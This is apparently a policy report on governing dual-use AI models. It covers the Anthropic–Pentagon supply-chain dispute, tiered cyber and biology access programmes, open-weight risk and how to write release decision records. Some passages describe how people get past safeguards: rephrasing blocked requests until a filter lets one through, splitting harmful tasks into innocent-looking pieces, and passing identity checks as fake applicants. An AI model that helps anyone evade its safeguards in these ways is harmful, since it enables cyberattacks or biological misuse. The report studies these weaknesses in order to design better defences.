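The limits on military use were contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitoring could not block anything. The policy therefore depended on the Pentagon to report its own breaches. This is weak control, although a military customer has good reasons not to let a supplier read its classified prompts.

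### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

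On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days.

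Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises from the appeals court's opinion. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

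The government's lawyer later told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that did not trust the model could simply stop buying it. Thayer defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the supplier of a mission-critical product creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

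The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington.

On 27 August, the California court set aside the designation under the defence procurement statute, Section 3252. It found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once the government had deployed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing beforehand.

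On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The majority held that "manipulating" a product need not involve a bad motive. It reasoned that even if Anthropic has no remote switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the statute as covering deception and subversion but not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any replacement supplier could face the same threat.

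The difference between the statutes explains only part of the courts' disagreement. Their findings on access are compatible, because a supplier can lack access to the model already in use and still control the next one. Their findings on free speech conflict, since the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

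The Pentagon's concern about future versions is legitimate, because a customer that depends on a model also depends on its developer's later choices. But the same concern applies to every developer that trains its own models. Anthropic differed in stating its limits openly, and if such limits can lead to a security label, other suppliers have a reason not to disclose theirs. The Pentagon could have protected itself by choosing another supplier, which both sides agreed it was free to do. The majority answered that removing Claude from contractors' work case by case would have been slow and uncertain.

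The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. That prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed pro-government rulings, which is limited evidence for a forecast.

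The label concerns the Pentagon's reliance on a supplier, so a record should not treat it as a finding that Claude is dual-use. The Commerce Department's export letters of June 2026, by contrast, concerned access to particular models.

### Records of military use

During the US–Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The military used Palantir's Maven targeting system in the war, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in June that he did not know what role, if any,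 Claude had played in the strike.

A developer cannot settle such a question if it cannot see how a military customer uses its model. The customer would need to have logged which version it ran, how old the intelligence was, what the system recommended, and who checked and approved the target. A contract can require these logs and name an independent body with the clearance to read them.

International rules are unlikely to require this soon. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

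## Turning a classification into release and access rules

A military contract sets the terms for one customer, but for everyone else the developer has to turn its classification into general rules about who may use the model, in what form and for which tasks. In choosing these rules, it should consider what it could still do if the classification proved wrong.

### Five levels of access

The table lists the main options, from most to least restrictive.

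| Release option | What the developer can still monitor | What it can still change or withdraw | Classification that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Its own staff's use | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | A severe capability without adequate safeguards, or tests too uncertain to rule one out |
| Government or named partners only | Whatever the contract allows, which may be little on a military network | Future versions, and usually each partner's access | A severe capability that a few defenders could use to protect many people |
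| Verified users | Requests and answers, linked to a known person or organisation | One user's access, or everyone's | A dangerous capability that an identifiable group of professionals needs |
| General API access with safeguards | Requests and answers, often from people whose identity nobody has checked | Filters, accounts and the model itself | No threshold reached, or dangerous abilities that filters can separate from ordinary use |
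| Open weights | Only what users choose to publish | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Little uplift over what anyone can already download, even after hostile fine-tuning |

Even the first option carries some risk, because employees can misuse a model and outsiders can steal it. Withdrawing access also has limits, since a developer that closes an account cannot take back a working exploit that its model has already written for the user.

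Unlike the other options, releasing open weights is irreversible. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, people can keep the old one and pass it on. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer will rarely know who has broken it. When the evidence is doubtful, it therefore makes sense to start with tight access and loosen it later.

In what NTIA calls a staged release, the developer widens access as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI made the idea famous in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February but held back the largest for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. In November it released the largest version too, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Each stage was a larger model with open weights. Today developers more often keep the weights and give a wider group of users access at each stage.

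### Checking the request and the user

A developer can choose an option between no access and open weights by deciding whether to answer each request. But a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question, and a filter that uses only the text has to treat them alike. Asking users to explain themselves doesn't help much, since anyone can claim to work in a laboratory.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking the content and the user separately:

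1. Before launch, the developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
2. When a request arrives, the model starts to answer, and a classifier sorts the answer into a category.
3. If the category requires credentials, the system checks whether the user has them.
4. The system then delivers the answer or stops it. If it stops the answer for lack of credentials, it tells the user which ones are missing.

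Suppose a user asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, but so might someone who wants to hide a virus from the immune system and has split that plan into innocent-looking questions. In Wybitul's scheme, a researcher at a recognised institution would get the answer, but an anonymous user would not. Nobody would get an answer to a plainly harmful request, whatever their credentials.

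Wybitul suggests starting with only two categories. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisational email address and confirmation from the institution. If the classifier was unsure, the system would deliver the answer but log it for later review. The system would also log verified users' requests.

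The classifier is the weak point because a separate filter has to be fast, so it is often much less capable than the model it monitors and can miss content that the model can interpret. Wybitul proposes building the classifier into the model with a technique called gradient routing. During training, examples from a risky field would adjust only one small module, and a gate would be trained to switch that module on whenever a task required knowledge from that field. Switching it on would trigger the credential check. Nobody has shown that this works in large models, and the developer would have to choose the risk categories before training.

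The paper's title overstates what the scheme can do, even if the classifier works well. The scheme stops someone from getting a harmful task done in pieces only if at least one piece falls into a restricted category. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 guide from the AI security company Irregular, gives a counterexample. A port scanner, which looks for ways into a computer over a network, consists of a script that counts through a list and code that connects to an address, both of which look like general programming. Credentials don't reveal intentions either, so a dishonest virologist would pass the check.

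### More choices than yes or no

Irregular lists five possible responses to a cybersecurity request: allow it, allow it and monitor, allow it after verification, refuse it and monitor, or refuse it without monitoring. Monitoring after a refusal is useful because an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95^20). A developer that watches for repeated refusals can close the account long before the twentieth attempt.

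Irregular recommends choosing among these responses by considering four things:

- How harmful the request looks. Code that encrypts most of a file system with a non-standard method is more likely to be for ransomware than for privacy.
- How advanced it is. Undergraduate-level techniques are easy to find elsewhere, so blocking them achieves little. Few people need expert techniques, and most of those who do work for organisations that can vouch for them.
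- Who is asking. A new user who immediately wants advanced exploits is more worrying than one with a long record of defensive work.
- When they ask. A developer might refuse to write an exploit for a flaw announced yesterday but allow one for an old flaw that most people have patched.

Testing how advanced a request is seems the most useful approach, because most users are unaffected and those who must show credentials are the most likely to have them. The other tests are easier to game. A patient criminal can build up an innocent history, and old software flaws remain dangerous to organisations that update slowly, as hospitals often do.

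Another option is to pass blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. The user still gets an answer, but without the stronger model's expertise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked in this way, including many it knew were harmless. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Launching early was better for most users, since programmers, for example, lost nothing, but nearly all of the burden fell on biologists.

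### What verification gains and what it costs

A hypothetical example shows why filters annoy so many honest people. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest:

malicious requests stopped = 100 × 0.95 = 95

legitimate requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only about one blocked request in 530 is malicious. Having people review every blocked request, at a minute each, would take about 835 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 100 people.

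Now suppose the developer lets users verify themselves, and verification clears 80% of the blocked legitimate requests and 2% of the blocked malicious ones.

| Requests per day | Filter alone | Filter and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, stopped | 95 | 93 |
| Malicious, answered | 5 | 7 |
| Legitimate, wrongly blocked | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Verification lets through 40,000 more legitimate requests a day and about two more malicious ones, or one for every 21,000 legitimate requests. If a wrongful block costs the user $5 in lost time on average, verification saves $200,000 a day, so it is worthwhile if each additional malicious request causes less than about $105,000 of damage on average. Many requests for help with hacking probably fall below that figure. A request that helped someone release a dangerous pathogen could cause many thousands of times that much damage, so biology needs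 stricter verification than most cybersecurity work.

The 0.5% false-alarm rate is plausible. At that rate, a session of ten requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The trade publication VKTR reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

The 2% figure is more doubtful because attackers will look for ways to pass verification. If they passed 20% of the time, the system would stop only 76 malicious requests a day, far fewer than the filter alone. Their successes would also cluster, since an attacker who takes over one verified account can use it for every request. A good access programme therefore checks both who users are and how well they protect their accounts.

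### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which started by giving named partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. About 50 organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the first, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had a similar model.

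By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

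Selecting partners by the number of people they protect is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool. But the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the safety gained, because a flaw stays open until someone repairs it. Anthropic said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A list of 10,000 unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

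In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. Later that month it released Fable 5 to the public with filters, and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. In October it let security professionals in general apply for access to Mythos-class models. Access had widened in about six months from a list of partners to applicants who met published criteria.

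### Current programmes for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that reduce safeguards for people and organisations they have approved. The table describes these programmes as they stood in late 2026. A penetration test is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised.

| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
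| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models for code review, malware analysis and incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security work and its intended use | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; specialised models for security testing |
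| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo identification or business registration; account security | Incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
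| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Affiliation, research purpose and controls on insiders | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Vetting by Anthropic | Several models with looser biology safeguards |

Some limits remain after approval. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every access level. Approved organisations must also turn on access for particular teams, and Anthropic advises them to give the most powerful level only to staff whose work is still blocked at lower levels. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so even approved users must turn it on.

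Access levels with similar names can differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

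The difference arises because an outside filter blocks some requests to OpenAI's models, while the models have learned in training to decline others. Daybreak Blue removed the filter but left the model's training as it was, so OpenAI had to train a separate model to answer the requests that the original still declined. The test contained only advanced requests, so it doesn't show that Daybreak Blue is useless for reviewing code or investigating a break-in. But a developer cannot assume that switching off a filter will give verified users what they need.

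In biology, the checks focus more on the institution. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the research must fit the applicant's institutional mission. An organisation can attest that it has ways to report misconduct, controls on staff with privileged access and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These precautions are sensible because the most dangerous user of a biology model may be a qualified scientist with a legitimate job. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, requires a separate eligibility review.

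Anthropic's biology programme offers professional researchers access that the company's filter had denied them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for the model without going through the cybersecurity programme. Separate programmes are useful because vaccine laboratories and penetration testers each need only the capabilities relevant to their own field.

### Who gets left out

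The first objection to trusted access is that it favours large organisations. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Individuals can now apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only for the lower levels of access. Daybreak Blue, for example, gives an independent researcher OpenAI's newest models with standard safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders, also in June, signed an open letter against a government order restricting two of Anthropic's models. The letter suggests how much defenders think they lose without access.

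Small defenders can benefit from a restricted model without using it themselves. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its model on behalf of clients, provided that the clients receive only finished results and never prompt the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced that the model would run inside its code-scanning product, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own products. These arrangements may be better than direct access for a small hospital that has nobody to run penetration tests. They are little help to an independent researcher who develops new attack methods so that others can defend against them.

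Anthropic accepts a small testing firm without formal accreditation if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, has two certified testers, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements seem fair, though reviews at this level have been taking longer than the two-week target.

Foreign researchers have a harder time getting access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, though a person's location is weak evidence of their intentions. Requiring institutional credentials can also exclude people, because a reviewer will recognise a famous university more easily than a small one in a poor country. Developers could rely more on membership of international professional bodies. Anthropic already accepts full membership of FIRST, a worldwide association of incident-response teams, as evidence that a testing firm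 is genuine.

Verification also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic may ask individuals for a passport and a live photograph, and by default it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. A penetration tester's conversations may list open flaws in a client's network, so the logs that help detect misuse are also a target for theft. Wybitul proposes that third parties check identities, which would limit what the developer learns. Anthropic is developing a system for automated monitoring of data held in the customer's own storage. The system is not yet generally available, but some customers are already exempt from data retention.

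The companies running these programmes also have commercial interests. Both sell security products and decide which other security firms may use their strongest models. Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot, and OpenAI says that no purchase guarantees access. But Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI has had to remove some individual accounts' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. Letting users appeal to someone outside the company would be an easy improvement.

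### Open weights and marginal risk

All these restrictions achieve much less if people can download an equally capable model. In 2024, NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models compared with closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the models and be ready to act. It also warned that if other countries did not restrict open weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

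This is still the right question, but the answer has become less reassuring. In 2024, the leading closed models gave weapon-makers little that they could not find elsewhere, so an open model of similar ability added little. By August 2026, Anthropic thought that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help in biology that was available nowhere else, and it used filters to block that help. The first open-weight model with the same ability would make all of that help available, and a second would add much less. The first developer to publish such a model therefore creates the most marginal risk. Developers should compare their models with what people can already use without safeguards, not with the best model behind a filter.

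The comparison also changes quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If so, restricting access gives defenders only months to prepare. That is useful in cybersecurity, because software makers can repair flaws in that time. It may be less useful in biology, where vaccines and systems for detecting outbreaks usually take longer to build. OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers of biological defences, which is one way to make better use of the time.

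A government could forbid developers to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. NTIA warned that such restrictions might drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules, and noted an argument that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech. It thought narrow restrictions might do less harm than broad ones.

Access rules for closed models may also push some users towards open ones. Most businesses would hardly notice the rules, since a company that wants a customer-service assistant has no reason to apply for Daybreak Red. The people most likely to switch are those the programmes turn away, including attackers and independent researchers. Restrictions on closed models still make sense while those models are clearly ahead in a dangerous field, but a developer should reconsider them whenever a comparable open model appears.

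### Restricting what a model discovers

A developer may also have to restrict what its model discovers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Its researchers reported them to Google, and the company described one in detail after Google had repaired it. OpenAI gave much less detail about its other findings, including more than 400 flaws in the core of an unnamed operating system, while repairs continued.

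Restricting a finding achieves little if a customer can ask the same model to find it again. The model therefore needs safeguards too, but these are hard to design because a filter that blocked only one narrow line of work might reveal where the flaw is.

A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, would be harder to keep secret. A software maker can often repair an ordinary flaw within weeks or months, but replacing a form of encryption can take years when it is built into many devices and services. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else makes the same discovery, the chance that someone will have made it within two years is 71% (1 − 0.95^24).

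If a few companies paused such research until the replacements are in place, their competitors could still continue, and people who must change their encryption need research to show that the new system is sound. These are reasons against a pause, even if every new attack adds to the danger. The case for withholding the details of a working attack is stronger, provided the developer says what would end the secrecy, such as a completed repair or publication by someone else.

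## What the decision record should contain

A developer that restricts a model will later have to explain the restriction to people who took no part in the decision, such as a regulator, a rejected applicant or a new head of security. Several laws and voluntary codes already require parts of that explanation, so a large developer that follows them has most of the material for a governance decision record.

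### Existing duties to document

Article 6(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such a record. The Act lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, but a provider can conclude that its system is an exception, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before selling the system and show it to national authorities on request. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the Act's other rules for the listed uses.

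Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have wider duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The EU's Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may prove compliance in other ways.

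Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company prepares a Model Report that describes the model, explains why the company considers its risks acceptable and records how it decided to go ahead. The company must also state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. These conditions are the nearest official equivalent of a reclassification trigger, an event named in advance that obliges the decision-maker to review a classification.

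California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers.

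Export law requires exporters to keep records of what they sent and to whom, but a company that decides it needs no licence generally has no duty to write down why. The voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The 2024 US framework for national security AI required agencies, but not developers, to produce written assessments.

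Large developers already publish system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches passages from companies' public documents to the measures in a draft of the Code. Such a comparison shows which of the companies' promises overlap with those measures, but not whether the companies keep them.

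In the table, "synthesis" marks a field that no law, code or common company practice clearly requires but that a later reader would need.

| Field | Main source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | AI Act and SB 53 for the model; system cards for the versions tested | Law, extended by company practice |
| Question decided and authority | Code of Practice; company safety policies | Voluntary code and company practice |
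| Criteria and their version | SB 53 | Law for large developers |
| Civilian, military and harmful uses | Intended uses under SB 53; end use under export rules | Law in part; considering all three together is synthesis |
| Evidence and test conditions | AI Act; Code of Practice | Law, with the detail in the Code |
| Uncertainty and missing evidence | Code of Practice; NIST framework | Voluntary |
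| Alternatives rejected | None | Synthesis |
| Safeguards and how they were tested | Code of Practice; company safeguards reports | Voluntary code and company practice |
| Export determination | US and EU export rules | Law for the transaction; synthesis for the reasons |
| Decision and access conditions | SB 53 | Law for general restrictions |
| Dissent | None | Synthesis |
| Signatories | Company safety policies | Company practice |
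| Expiry date and triggers | Code of Practice | Voluntary code; a fixed expiry date is synthesis |

### What each field is for

The record should identify the model's weights, its stage of training, and the filters and tools connected during testing. A product name is not precise enough, since Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model. In *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, Mahajan agrees with the conclusion of Anthropic's biology assessment of Claude Opus 5 but criticises the assessment, partly because one piece of evidence came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training had finished. A poor result from an early copy is weak evidence about the final model, and readers can discount it only if the record identifies which copy was tested.

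The record should state a question narrow enough to answer, such as "May verified organisations use the model for penetration testing until June?", so that the signatory knows what evidence to look for. "Is the model safe?" is too broad. The record should also name the law or company policy that gives the signatory the authority to decide. The criteria need a version number and a date so that a reader can check whether the company set them before it had any results.

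The record should list civilian, military and harmful uses side by side, so that the assessor has to consider all three.

METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) is a useful example of how to record test conditions. It states that METR had API access for ten business days and could see the model's written reasoning. It also states that METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. These details show that the assessment was quick and based largely on second-hand evidence, which readers could not have learned from the statement "METR evaluated the model" alone.

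Missing evidence needs its own entry because readers tend to treat a gap in the record as a good result. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A table of scores would not have shown that the test was too easy. According to Mahajan, Anthropic skipped studies with human participants for Opus 5 because it had no time. Lack of time is an understandable reason, and the record should state it.

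The record should include the alternatives the company rejected and why, so that it can reconsider them when circumstances change. If a company chose verified access only because its filter was poor, a better filter is a reason to reconsider general access. The safeguards entry should contain test results as well as a list of measures. The export determination should name the control list entries the company checked and the date it checked them, since entries are added and removed, as 4E091 was.

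The dissent field is the one most likely to be left empty, because people dislike signing a document that records a colleague's disagreement. It is also one of the most useful, since a dissenter has often identified the assumption that will fail first. Named people with the power to stop the release should sign the record, because if only "the safety committee" signs, no individual has to read it closely.

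### A record for a hypothetical model

Pellam is an imaginary American company with a general-purpose model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its full record might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | PL-014, version 1, 1 December 2026. Confidential |
| Model | Pellam 2, build 2.0.7, final weights of 9 November 2026; filter version 5; code-execution tool |
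| Question and authority | Who outside the company may use this build? Chief executive decides, under section 4 of the Cyber Policy |
| Criteria | Cyber Policy 2.1, dated 2 September, before testing: restrict any model that exploits at least 20% of the flaws in the test set without expert help |
| Uses | Civilian: repairing flaws, authorised penetration tests. Military: the same, plus offensive cyber operations. Harmful: ransomware, data theft, sabotage of hospitals and utilities |
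| Evidence | Exploited 21 of 60 flaws (35%), all published after its training data ended. Ten attempts per flaw; debugger; no internet; version trained not to refuse. Best downloadable model, same conditions: 4 of 60 (7%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% range for the 35%: 24% to 48%. Not tested: industrial control systems, novice users, commercial scanning tools |
| Alternatives rejected | General access with filters: too many harmful requests get through. Named partners only: leaves out most small security firms. Open weights: irreversible |
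| Safeguards | Filter stopped 188 of 200 harmful requests (94%) and wrongly blocked 36 of 6,000 legitimate ones (0.6%). Identity checks passed 2 of 40 fake applicants (5%; 95% range 1% to 17%), both posing as individuals |
| Export | Weights stay on US servers. Counsel, 24 November: no list entry found for the weights; model not specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software. Exploit code in answers may be controlled technology, so exploit writing is off outside the US until BIS answers the request of 25 November |
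| Decision | Dual-use, restricted. API only. Verified organisations: all functions, subject to the export limit. Verified individuals: code review and malware analysis |
| Dissent | Head of red-teaming wanted no individuals for three months, because of the two fake applicants. Chief executive chose to bar individuals from exploit writing instead |
| Signatures | Prepared by the head of evaluations, reviewed by an outside security firm (fixed fee, no shares), approved by the chief executive; names and dates attached |
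| Expiry and triggers | 1 June 2027; no new users after that without renewal. Earlier if: new tool or fine-tuned version; weekly filter test below 90%; suspected theft of weights; a downloadable model exploits 14 of the 60 flaws |

The classification is fairly well supported, because even the bottom of the 95% range is above the 20% criterion. The evidence for the identity checks is weaker, since only 40 fake applicants tried them and the results are compatible with a true failure rate of 17%. The dissenter therefore has a good argument, and the chief executive's compromise depends on the assumption that individuals can do little harm with code review and malware analysis. The reviewer who renews the record in June should examine that assumption first.

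The trigger of 14 flaws is two-thirds of Pellam 2's score. Pellam could defend a higher or lower figure, but choosing one in advance stops it from deciding that each new rival model isn't comparable.

### A weak version of the same record

Now suppose Pellam had written this instead.

| Weak entry | What a reviewer could not learn |
|---|---|
| "Pellam 2 was assessed in line with our Cyber Policy." | Which build, which version of the policy, and what Pellam had to decide |
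| "Experts tested the model extensively and found no unacceptable risk." | The score, the number of attempts, the comparison with downloadable models, and what nobody tested |
| "The model has robust safeguards." | How many harmful requests got through, and whether anyone tried to fool the identity checks |
| "Access is limited to trusted users and complies with applicable law." | What individuals may do, and that an export question is still open |
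| "Leadership approved the release." | Who signed, and that the head of red-teaming disagreed |
| "We will continue to monitor developments." | What would change the decision, and when anyone will look at it again |

Pellam's lawyers might prefer this version because it contains little that anyone could prove false. It would also have needed no changes if the filter had stopped 120 of 200 harmful requests instead of 188. A drafter can test any sentence by asking whether a much worse result would have required changing it.

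Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the related argument that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they do not usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where even the methods of measurement are in dispute. Cyber and biological tests are somewhat more developed, so developers have less excuse for being vague about them.

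### Keeping a full record and a public summary

Some of Pellam's record should stay private. For example, details of how the two fake applicants got through could help a criminal. But if separate teams write the confidential record and the public summary, the two are likely to become inconsistent.

The safest method is to derive the summary from the full record, field by field. Each field appears in full, in shortened form, or as a note saying that the company has withheld it and why. The same people sign both versions, and the outside reviewer reads both and says whether the summary would mislead someone who had not seen the full record. SB 53 already requires part of this. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to describe what kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

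Pellam could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full record, a short string calculated from the file. Changing a single character of the file changes the string, so an auditor who receives the record years later can check that it is the version that existed when the hash was published. This makes it very difficult to alter the record undetected, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true.

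Reviewers have compared versions of a report before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. But looking for redactions is not enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey that the report only summarised.

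Developers should keep the decision record for the longest period that any applicable rule requires. American export rules generally require exporters to keep records for five years. EU rules also require five years, but count from the end of the calendar year of the export. Records of an export on 10 February 2027 would therefore have to be kept until February 2032 under the American rule and until the end of 2032 under the European one. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical files for ten years after the system goes on the market, and the Code of Practice sets the same period for a general-purpose model's documentation. A simple policy is to keep the record for ten years after the developer stops offering the model. Open weights never leave circulation, so their record should be kept indefinitely. Users' conversations contain personal data and should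 usually be stored for a much shorter time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on how a full record and a public summary can differ is about the speed of AI research, not dual-use. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. A model reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

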